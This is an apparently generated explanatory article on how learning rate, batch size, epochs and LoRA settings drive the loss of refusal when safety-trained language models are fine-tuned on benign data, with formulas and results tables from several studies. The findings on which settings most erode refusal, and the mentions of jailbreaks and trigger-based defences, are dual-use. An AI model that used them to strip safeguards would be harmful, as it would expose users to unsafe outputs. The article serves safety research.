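# How learning rate and number of epochs affect refusal loss in benign fine-tuning

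## Refusal, fine-tuning and the amount of training

Benign fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data that contain no harmful requests or answers. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general chat model to a task such as solving mathematics problems or answering customers. It can also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found it again in seven chat models.

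Fine-tuning runs differ widely in how much training they apply. One way to study the effect on refusal is to treat that amount as a dose, described by the learning rate, batch size, number of steps, number of epochs and schedule together. Some related work instead uses "dose" for the share of harmful data, such as the percentage of harmful training answers in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) or the share of unsafe pictures in an image model's training data in *No Safe Dose* (2026). In benign fine-tuning the harmful share is always zero, and only the amount of training varies.

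### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. This objective does not distinguish harmful requests from other requests. Developers add that distinction afterwards, most often through instruction tuning, which trains the model on example prompts with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model towards answers that human raters prefer.

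In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the model first trains on safety data that pair prompts with suitable answers, then goes through preference optimisation. For the second stage, the model produces three answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model labels them. If the three include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the unsafe answer. The safety data also include short harmless requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain". Without these, almost every short task request in the data would come with a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse short requests in general.

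OpenAI long trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to decline outright, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls a refusal boundary. OpenAI's announcement of the same work describes a newer method, introduced with GPT-5, that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. Reasoning models can also work through a safety policy before refusing. In a sample from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, o1 decodes a disguised request, considers the relevant policy in its written reasoning, and then declines. All these behaviours depend on the model's weights, which later fine-tuning changes.

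### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers usually test refusal by giving the model the same list of harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues gathered 330 such prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, and refusal loss is the fall in that rate after fine-tuning.

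Many studies report the attack success rate (ASR) instead, even where nobody is attacking anything. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, define it for K harmful prompts h₁ to h_K as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S\big(f_\theta(h_i)\big)$$

where f_θ(h) is the model's answer to prompt h, and S is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Everything then depends on S. With keyword matching, an answer is safe if it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I can't comply". With a judge model, a second language model reads the answer and grades it. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 assign a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 and reported both the average score and the share of answers that scored 5. Kim and colleagues used keyword matching and also a GPT-4 judge, under which any score below 5 counts as safe.

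These measures can give very different results for the same answers. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts (score 1), gives vague and partly harmful answers to 10 (score 3), and helps fully with the other 10 (score 5). Its refusal rate is 80%. The ASR is 20% by keyword matching and 10% by a judge that counts only scores of 5, and the average harmfulness score is 1.6.

Some judges grade refusal rather than harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, ran two evaluators side by side, one to decide whether the model refused or complied and the other to decide whether the exchange contains harmful content. An answer that explains the dangers of a request and gives no usable help is neither a refusal nor harmful, so a model can lose refusals without a matching rise in harm. For models that write out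 their reasoning, researchers must also choose which text to grade. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, delete the reasoning and score only the final answer. Keyword lists and judge models also make outright mistakes, some large enough to change the shape of a curve.

### What fine-tuning minimises

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning. The training set holds N pairs of a prompt x and a reference answer y, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the reference answers more probable. Token by token, as in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) but summed over the dataset, the quantity to minimise is

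$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. π_θ is the probability the model assigns to token t of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so poorly predicted tokens dominate. The sum normally includes only the answer's tokens.

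With benign data, the formula has no term for refusal. The inputs x include no harmful prompts, so the loss does not change when the model stops refusing such prompts. Any change in refusal is a side effect of weight changes that improve the model's fit to the benign data.

### Steps, epochs, learning rate and schedule

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way. In the plainest version, stochastic gradient descent, the update at step k is

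$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_j(\theta_k)$$

where B is the batch size, ℓ_j is the loss on example j of the batch, and η_k is the learning rate, the number that scales the size of the update. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

The number of examples per update can differ from the published batch size. When a batch does not fit into memory, gradient accumulation can add up the gradients from several smaller batches before making one update. The effective batch size is then the device batch times the number of accumulated batches. *Reasoning Core* (2026) used an effective batch size of 8 in every run, either as one batch of 8 or as eight batches of 1. Packing joins several short examples into one long sequence, so a batch can contain more examples than its stated size. *How I Aligned Your Model* used batches of 128 packed sequences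 with up to 8 documents each, so one step could cover up to 1,024 documents.

The learning rate rarely stays fixed. A schedule sets its value at each step, and the published figure is usually the peak. *Reasoning Core* lowers the rate in a straight line to zero. A cosine schedule follows half a wave, slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again near the end:

$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

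for a run of K steps. Many runs begin with a warm-up, a short stretch in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Some never reach zero: *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) uses a cosine schedule with a floor of 5e-6 (that is, 0.000005).

### Why LoRA and full fine-tuning rates differ

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W it uses

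$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where A and B are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared inner dimension and α is a fixed scaling factor. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 16 have about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many.

The learning rate scales the updates to W in full fine-tuning, but in LoRA it scales the updates to A and B, which affect the model only through their product, multiplied by α/r. B normally starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect early in training and more effect as B grows. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the result as an effective learning rate that rises during training even when the nominal rate is constant.

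Learning rates from two LoRA runs may not be comparable either. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, show that rank, multiplier, starting values and learning rate jointly set the size of the update. With the usual start (A random, B zero) and a multiplier of 1, their theory says to halve the learning rate when the rank quadruples. With a multiplier of 1/r, where r is the rank, the best rate hardly depends on rank. If B starts random and A at zero, with a multiplier of 1, the best LoRA rate matches the best rate for full fine-tuning.

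In common configurations, Thinking Machines put the best LoRA rate at about 10 times the best full fine-tuning rate, and perhaps 15 times in runs under about 100 steps. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a ratio of about 33, with the optimum near 1e-3 for LoRA and 3e-5 for full fine-tuning. A rate of 1e-4 is therefore above their optimum for full fine-tuning but only a tenth of their optimum for LoRA. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people who switch methods often keep the old rate by mistake. These ratios compare the rates that gave the lowest loss on the data being learned. They do not establish which LoRA rate reduces refusal as much as a given full fine-tuning rate, and there is no obvious reason why that ratio should be the same.

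### The arithmetic of dose

The number of steps follows from three settings:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs}\times\text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Ren and colleagues' default run uses 20,480 examples, a batch size of 256 and 8 epochs, which gives 80 steps per epoch and 640 in total.

The cumulative learning rate, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, reflects the size of each update as well as the number of steps. At a constant 5e-5, 640 steps sum to 0.032. A cosine schedule that falls from 5e-5 to zero averages half its peak, so its sum is about 0.016. Ren and colleagues also use a warm-up over the first 10% of steps, which leaves the cosine sum at about 0.016 because a linear rise from zero averages half the peak too. The same warm-up before a constant rate gives 0.0304. A cosine schedule that falls to 5e-6 instead of zero, with no warm-up, would give about 0.0176.

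For Adam, the optimiser whose variant AdamW is standard in this work, the sum roughly limits how far each weight can move. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, and *Adam* (2014) shows that a single update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. With very sparse gradients, the limit rises to about three times the learning rate at the usual settings. A cumulative rate of 0.016 thus means that a typical weight can move about 0.016 from its starting value if every update points the same way. Real updates partly cancel, so the actual distance is usually smaller. In LoRA, the sum limits how far the entries of A and B move, so the totals for the two methods are no more comparable than their learning rates.

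The accumulated learning rate also has some theoretical support. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it tracks training progress better than the step count does when the learning rate varies. They derived this for stochastic gradient descent in a simplified regression problem and applied it to language-model pretraining, so extending it to refusal is an assumption. Their equations also show why no single number can fully measure the amount of training. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so two runs with the same accumulated rate but different batch sizes differ in how much noise affects their training.

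### Why epochs, steps and rate are hard to separate

Changing one setting usually changes another. The runs below all use 20,480 examples and a peak rate of 5e-5, without warm-up.

| Epochs | Batch size | Schedule | Steps | Cumulative learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | cosine | 640 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 256 | constant | 640 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 256 | cosine | 80 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 32 | cosine | 5,120 | 0.128 |
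| 1 | 32 | cosine | 640 | 0.016 |

Going from one epoch to eight at batch size 256 repeats the data, but it also multiplies the number of steps and the cumulative learning rate by eight. If refusal falls, either the repetition or the extra updates may be responsible. Changing the batch size at a fixed number of epochs also changes the number of steps. A batch size of 256 gives an eighth as many steps as a batch size of 32, so an apparent benefit of large batches could come from less training. Experimenters sometimes can't vary these settings separately. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, the number of epochs was the only training setting they could control.

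An experiment can separate the effects of epochs and steps by keeping the number of steps fixed. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over about 2,500 examples with one pass over about 20,000, using 640 steps and a batch size of 32 for both. The runs differed in whether examples repeated. Few studies of refusal include this kind of comparison.

Schedules also make it harder to interpret plots of refusal by epoch, which researchers produce from checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Halfway through a cosine run, the model has already received about 82% of the cumulative learning rate. A curve that flattens over the later epochs may therefore mean that refusal has stopped responding to training, or only that the learning rate has become very low. The first checkpoint of an eight-epoch run also isn't equivalent to a complete one-epoch run. In the example above, its cumulative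 rate is about 0.0039, nearly double the 0.002 in the table.

Comparing results across papers is harder still, because both training and evaluation can differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the original experiments for SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, trained different layers and used different LoRA ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful test questions and judges.

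### What a dose-response curve would show

A dose-response curve plots the refusal rate against the training dose, with the model, data and scoring method held fixed. Its points can be checkpoints from one run or the final models from separate runs.

When refusal rate is plotted against the amount of training, the slope shows how much refusal is lost for each added unit of training. One measure of that amount is the cumulative learning rate, which is the learning rate summed over all training steps. If this measure were adequate, doubling the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would reduce refusal by the same amount, and the curves for different learning rates would coincide. Where the curves differ, the learning rate affects refusal beyond its contribution to the sum.

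As fine-tuning continues, refusal might decline steadily from the first step, hold until some threshold and then collapse, or fall early and partly recover. Measuring refusal only before and after training can't distinguish these patterns. The difference matters in practice because a threshold, unlike a steady decline, would leave a range of training amounts that do almost no harm.

Choosing when to stop training requires measuring both refusal and performance on the fine-tuning task at the same amounts of training. Judged by refusal alone, the safest choice may be not to fine-tune at all. Stopping early helps if most of the task improvement comes before most of the refusal loss. If they happen together, stopping earlier preserves more refusal only by giving up some of the task improvement.

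## Learning rate and batch size

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. To imitate a user who takes no safety precautions, the researchers first removed the safety-related examples, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly.

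One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly was enough to weaken refusal in both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Alpaca, the share of the 330 harmful prompts that drew an answer with the top harmfulness score of 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Dolly, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2 and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prompts about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more likely than the rest to draw harmful answers.

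### Rates and batch sizes on Alpaca

OpenAI's service did not let users set the learning rate or batch size, so only the Llama-2 runs can show their effect. Qi and colleagues updated all of the model's weights using Meta's official recipe, with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128. They then repeated the Alpaca run with a higher rate and with smaller batches. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

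| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5e-5 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmful share at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 added about 7 percentage points to the harmful share at the lower learning rate and 12 at the higher one. The trend did not hold between 64 and 128, where the larger batch had a slightly higher harmful share at both learning rates, although the gap at 2e-5 was only one prompt out of 330.

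Every run lasted one epoch, so a batch size of 16 gave about 3,125 steps and a batch size of 128 gave about 390. Taking eight times as many steps raised the share of harmful responses by less than half, while multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 doubled it.

The cumulative learning rate (the learning rate summed over all updates) does not predict this pattern. If the rate stayed constant through the epoch, the total was about 0.063 for the run at 2e-5 with a batch size of 16, and about 0.020 for the run at 5e-5 with a batch size of 128. The second run made fewer, larger updates with less noise in each, and its total was less than a third of the first run's, yet it produced more harmful answers (34.2% against 23.6%).

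Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable gradient updates pull the model further from its safety training. That fits the effect of learning rate but fits the effect of batch size less well, because the learning rate largely determines the size of an update in AdamW, the optimizer they used. Small batches more likely weaken refusals by making the direction of each update noisier and by adding more steps.

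Two later experiments gave mixed results on small batches. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained on 2,000 Dolly examples, 1% of them from a set of benign examples they had picked to be unusually damaging to safety. Smaller batches led to substantially greater harmfulness. They point out that people with modest hardware may face a higher risk because they often have to use small batches.

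However, when Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 of the picked examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. With so little data, a batch size of 100 allows only one update per epoch, which may explain why harmfulness fell at larger batch sizes. The number of updates cannot explain the fall below 10, because smaller batches give the model more updates. At least on very small datasets, reducing the batch size does not always increase harmfulness.

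### Sweeps on Dolly

In 2025, Kim and colleagues varied the same settings over a wider range. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly. Their default run used AdamW with a learning rate of 2e-5, a batch size of 16 split evenly across two GPUs, and a schedule that cut the learning rate by 15% at each step.

| Setting | Values for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Values for Llama-3.2-1B |
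|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-5, 2e-5, 5e-5 | 2e-8, 2e-7, 5e-7, 2e-6 |
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Gradient accumulation | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

For each run, Kim and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and general usefulness on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with answers graded from 1 to 10 by GPT-4o. Runs with lower learning rates and larger batches had a lower ASR at similar MT-Bench scores. A low learning rate could look safe only because the model had learned little, so they trained the slower settings for more epochs, and the ASR was still lower.

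Gradient accumulation also lowered the ASR, again at similar MT-Bench scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that it smooths the updates. Accumulating 20 batches of 16 examples gives 320 examples per update, so one pass through the 14,400 Dolly examples takes 45 updates instead of 900. Accumulation lets someone whose hardware only holds small batches train with a large effective batch, which removes much of the disadvantage that Guan and colleagues describe.

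Part of the benefit may come from making fewer updates. In this example, training with accumulation would take 20 epochs to get back to 900 updates. The extra epochs in the sweeps narrow that gap, but the runs with large and small batches may still have received different numbers of updates.

Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights moved further from the original tended to have a higher ASR. In a separate test, they added random noise to the weights instead of training them. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety had disappeared, while its MT-Bench score was declining only slowly. They explain both results with a safety basin, a region of weight space around the aligned model where refusal stays largely intact. On this account, high learning rates and small batches move the model out of the basin before it loses its general abilities.

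### What tuning gained and what it cost

After the sweeps, Kim and colleagues compared the default recipe with the best settings they had found. They added two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3, and several more tests, including SafetyInstruct and WildJailbreak. SafetyInstruct contains plain harmful instructions, while WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal, and complicated but harmless prompts that a model should answer. All the runs below used Dolly.

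| Model | Settings | AdvBench ASR | SafetyInstruct ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | default | 15.96% | 8.6% | 57.50% | 80.48% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | tuned | 4.62% | 5.0% | 48.85% | 74.76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | default | 63.46% | 30.6% | 83.10% | 88.57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | tuned | 13.27% | 6.2% | 66.70% | 80.00% |
| Phi-3 | default | 49.04% | 14.9% | 79.95% | 82.86% |
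| Phi-3 | tuned | 18.27% | 2.0% | 65.65% | 77.62% |

Unsafe answers to plain harmful requests fell from 83 to 24 out of 520 for Llama-2, and from 330 to 69 for Qwen2.5. Kim and colleagues say a judge model scored all of these tests, but their AdvBench figures for Llama-2 are identical to their keyword-matching results, so the AdvBench figures probably count answers that lack refusal phrases. The change for Llama-2 was smaller when GPT-4o was the judge, with the average harmfulness score falling from 1.594 to 1.338 on the five-point scale.

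The tuned Llama-2 still gave unsafe answers to 48.85% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and the other two models to about two thirds. All three models also answered fewer harmless prompts after tuning. For Llama-2, unsafe answers to jailbreaks fell by 8.7 percentage points and answers to harmless prompts by 5.7, so most of the change on this test was a general increase in caution, with only a small improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 improved more clearly, since their unsafe answers fell by 16.4 and 14.3 points and their answers to harmless prompts by 8.6 and 5.2.

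Results on other measures were mixed. All three models scored higher after tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Llama-2 produced slightly more toxic text (6.37% against 5.66%) on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for the model to continue. Its MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly but fell from 4.98 to 4.67 when Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on Alpaca.

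MT-Bench is also a weak measure of what a model gained from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues quote an official score of 6.27 for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Kim and colleagues used a different judge, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but their fine-tuned models probably did worse on MT-Bench than the model they started from. Similar scores would then show that two runs preserved similar amounts of general ability, but not whether they learned the new task equally well.

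### Very high rates

Guan and colleagues tested a range of learning rates on the 100 examples they had selected. Harmfulness rose to a plateau once the rate exceeded about 5e-5, and they conclude that a lower rate could be a simple and effective protection. Because of the plateau, a researcher who compares only rates well above 5e-5 could find little difference between them and wrongly conclude that the learning rate hardly matters. In the grid from Qi and colleagues, 5e-5 was the highest rate, and harm was still rising steeply between 2e-5 and 5e-5. The examples Guan and colleagues selected were unusually damaging, so the 5e-5 threshold may not apply to ordinary data.

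Guan and colleagues also took a model that had already lost much of its refusal and fine-tuned it again on 2,000 random examples. Higher learning rates made harmfulness fall more sharply when the examples were clinical questions and answers, but more gradually when they came from Dolly, the source of the first round's data. They attribute this pattern to overfitting and forgetting. Under this explanation, a high rate can weaken whatever the model learned most recently, which in a freshly aligned chat model includes refusal.

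High learning rates can also damage general ability more than safety. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a safety-trained Mistral model on Alpaca for one epoch, once at 1e-6 and once at 1e-5, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. At the higher rate, the safety score ended slightly lower. The helpfulness score, from a separate model that rates answers in general, fell much further.

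This is the opposite of the noise test by Kim and colleagues, in which safety declined first. The model may explain the difference. Sabbaghi and colleagues had trained this Mistral with their own method for making safety survive later fine-tuning, so its refusal was probably sturdier than an ordinary chat model's. The two studies also used different tests. A small drop in safety at a high learning rate does not mean that the rate was suitable, because the model may have become much worse at everything else.

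### How much of the loss is poor optimisation

Kim and colleagues conclude that poor training choices, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. Their results on plain harmful requests support this. With the same data, better settings removed 71% of the unsafe AdvBench answers for Llama-2, 79% for Qwen2.5 and 63% for Phi-3. On Alpaca, the ASR of Llama-2 fell by 56%, from 18.46% to 8.08%. They even reduced the ASR from 45.77% to zero on ten examples that Qi and colleagues had written to turn a model into an absolutely obedient agent. The grid from Qi and colleagues also supports the conclusion, since the worst combination of learning rate and batch size produced almost three times as many harmful answers as the best.

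The size of the improvement depends on the starting recipe, and the default in this comparison was harsh. Qi and colleagues trained their Alpaca model with the official recipe and a batch size of 128, and measured an ASR of 5.2% on the same 520 AdvBench prompts, also using keyword matching. Kim and colleagues' default run used the same model, dataset and learning rate but only 16 examples per update. Its ASR was 18.46%, which tuning reduced to 8.08%. The comparison is rough because the two studies may differ in system prompts, keyword lists and number of epochs. Still, it suggests that much of the gain came from increasing a very small batch size, and that Meta's recommended settings already did about as well as the tuned ones.

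However, those recommended settings did not preserve refusal. The model with an ASR of 5.2% on AdvBench gave answers that received the top harmfulness score on 16.1% of the 330 prompts that Qi and colleagues gathered. A model can therefore have an ASR near 5% on AdvBench, as the tuned Llama-2 did, and still refuse considerably less often on other harmful requests.

Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 still had ASRs of 13.27% and 18.27% even on AdvBench. Kim and colleagues' comparison doesn't include ASRs for these models before fine-tuning, so the models may already have given some of these unsafe answers before it. The same applies to the high ASR on jailbreaks. Llama-2's unsafe answers are easier to attribute to fine-tuning, because Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% on AdvBench before any fine-tuning.

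Kim and colleagues do not report which learning rate, batch size and accumulation gave the best results, so others cannot simply copy them. They describe the search for these settings as costly trial and error. When researchers pick the best of many runs using the same prompts as the final test, that run also looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

These experiments support a narrower claim than Kim and colleagues make. Poor settings can account for more than half of the unsafe answers to plain harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca. Good settings still leave some refusal loss in every model tested on these datasets, help much less against jailbreaks, and make the models less willing to answer harmless prompts.

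### Why a safe rate does not carry over

Models differ widely in the learning rates they tolerate. In the sweeps by Kim and colleagues, the highest rate for Llama-3.2-1B was 2e-6, a fifth of the lowest rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sabbaghi and colleagues treated 1e-5 as a high rate for Mistral, but it was the lowest rate in the sweep for Llama-2. With Kim and colleagues' default recipe, the ASR after training on Dolly ranged from 15.96% for Llama-2 to 63.46% for Qwen2.5.

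The choice of data can matter more than the learning rate or batch size. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on samples of ORCA, a Microsoft Research dataset of instructions with detailed explanations. The ASR was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. No learning rate or batch size tested on Dolly or Alpaca came close to the ORCA results, and the model also scored higher on MT-Bench after ORCA than after Dolly. A learning rate that looks safe on ORCA may therefore not be safe on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembles safety training data more closely than the other datasets do, but the similarity is so low (0.013, where 1 means identical structure) that they doubt it fully explains the difference.

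The two main studies disagree on whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. On Dolly, Kim and colleagues found LoRA much safer than default full fine-tuning, with an AdvBench ASR of 3.72% compared with 15.96%, and slightly safer than their tuned settings. On Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found LoRA less safe, with 25.2% of their prompts producing answers with the highest harmfulness score, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning.

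Batch size may explain most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the results from Qi and colleagues. Their LoRA run used a learning rate of 1e-4 and a batch size of 16, while their full fine-tuning run used 2e-5 and 128. Full fine-tuning at 2e-5 with a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, only five prompts fewer than LoRA. Too high a LoRA rate is a less likely cause, since 1e-4 is a tenth of the rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA, although they used other models. Neither study varied the LoRA rate on benign data, so their results don't show which LoRA rate causes as much refusal loss as a given rate in full fine-tuning.

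A learning rate of 5e-5 is not dangerous in itself. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat at that rate to sort news stories by topic, with 1,000 benign examples, a batch size of 8 and ten epochs, or 1,250 steps. Afterwards, 2.4% of the model's answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Qi and colleagues got 31.5% after full fine-tuning of the same model on Alpaca at the same nominal rate, with a batch size of 64 and about 780 steps. The runs differ in method, data and scoring, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

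How much a model's outputs have changed may be a better guide to refusal loss than the learning rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained Mistral models under 48 combinations of settings, with learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-4, one or two epochs, Alpaca or grade-school mathematics data, and either LoRA or full fine-tuning. For each run they computed the KL divergence per token, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's predicted probabilities. Most runs fell between 0.02 and 0.3, and above 0.3 helpfulness collapsed. In a related test with Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5, safety and helpfulness both declined as the divergence grew, but the larger models kept more of both, so no single divergence value is safe for all models.

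The learning rate also affects how well defences work. Yang and colleagues compared three defences across a range of learning rates, using training data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. SafeInstr adds examples of safe behaviour to the training data, and BEA trains in a hidden trigger that suppresses harmful answers. Both kept the share of unsafe answers low only within a narrow range of rates, and the share rose quickly outside it. Their own method, AsFT, penalises weight changes that depart from the direction in which safety training originally moved the model, and it worked over a wider range. The test does not show how these defences would perform in benign fine-tuning, because the training data included harmful examples, but it gives a reason to retest a defence whenever the learning rate changes.

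## Number of epochs and steps

In experiments on benign data, the share of harmful answers tends to rise in the first epoch or two, then often levels off or falls. A fall does not always mean the model has started refusing again, because a model that can no longer write coherent answers also gives fewer harmful ones.

### Longer runs on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo

After their one-epoch runs on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs and kept the other settings, which for Llama-2-7B-Chat were a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 128. They found that more epochs do not necessarily lead to more harmful answers. They tentatively attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and becomes worse at answering other requests, including harmful ones. If so, the harmfulness score could stop rising even if the model has not started refusing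 again, because the top score requires an answer that actually helps.

Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the learning rate. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly for up to ten epochs at 2e-5 and at 5e-5. At 5e-5 the attack success rate (ASR) was high early in training and stayed high. With the lower rate, they report a decrease from 15.56% to 8.56%, while the MT-Bench score stayed similar or improved, at about 3.9. If both percentages come from the run at 2e-5, as the wording suggests, further training nearly halved the ASR. (Neither percentage is a whole number of AdvBench's 520 prompts, so both are probably slightly off.)

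Kim and colleagues argue that a high learning rate pushes the model out of the safety basin so early that later epochs make little difference, while a lower rate lets it settle in a more stable region. They use this to explain why Qi and colleagues saw little effect of epochs. However, Qi and colleagues ran that test at 2e-5, the same rate at which Kim and colleagues saw the attack success rate (ASR) fall, so the learning rate cannot explain the difference between the two results. The batch size might, because Kim and colleagues' smaller default gave more than twice as many steps per epoch. The datasets and scoring methods also differed.

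Both studies nevertheless suggest that refusal does not fall steadily as training continues. They differ on whether the later model is safer or just less able to help. The stable MT-Bench score is some evidence against a general loss of ability during the later epochs, although the model had probably lost some ability before then.

### Five epochs on four newer models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, measured both safety and task accuracy after every epoch. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. They trained each model on five datasets:

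- Alpaca, with general instructions
- GSM8K, with school mathematics problems and worked solutions
- Science10k, with science questions and written reasoning
- ARC, with multiple-choice school science questions
- BoolQ, with true-or-false questions about a passage

All the runs used LoRA with a rank of 16 or 64, applied either to all the linear layers or only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers. These four combinations gave 80 runs of five epochs each. The learning rate rose to 2e-4 over the first 5% of steps and then fell linearly. At the usual batch size of 16, an epoch took about 140 steps on ARC, 470 on GSM8K and 800 on Alpaca. To measure safety, the researchers gave each checkpoint 1,840 harmful prompts from four sets and counted the answers that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, marked as unsafe.

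Task accuracy increased throughout training for nearly all models and tasks. Harmfulness generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. By the end, both 8B models gave about as many unsafe answers as before fine-tuning. Stopping after the second epoch could therefore produce a less accurate and less safe model than completing the training.

Of the two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B was the only model in the comparison that was more harmful on average after fine-tuning than before. The other, Qwen3-4B, started with unsafe answers to 27% of the prompts, far more than the rest, and generally became safer. The table shows the LoRA checkpoint with the highest task accuracy for each model on the two datasets with written reasoning.

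| Model | Unsafe before | GSM8K accuracy | Unsafe after GSM8K | Science10k accuracy | Unsafe after Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.39% | 9.70% → 35.78% | 11.23% | 26.13% → 55.40% | 10.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.11% | 45.94% → 68.46% | 6.93% | 48.07% → 74.07% | 3.62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.01% | 57.70% → 72.78% | 8.46% | 29.47% → 75.27% | 14.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80% | 44.43% → 76.80% | 7.03% | 23.73% → 77.73% | 5.71% |

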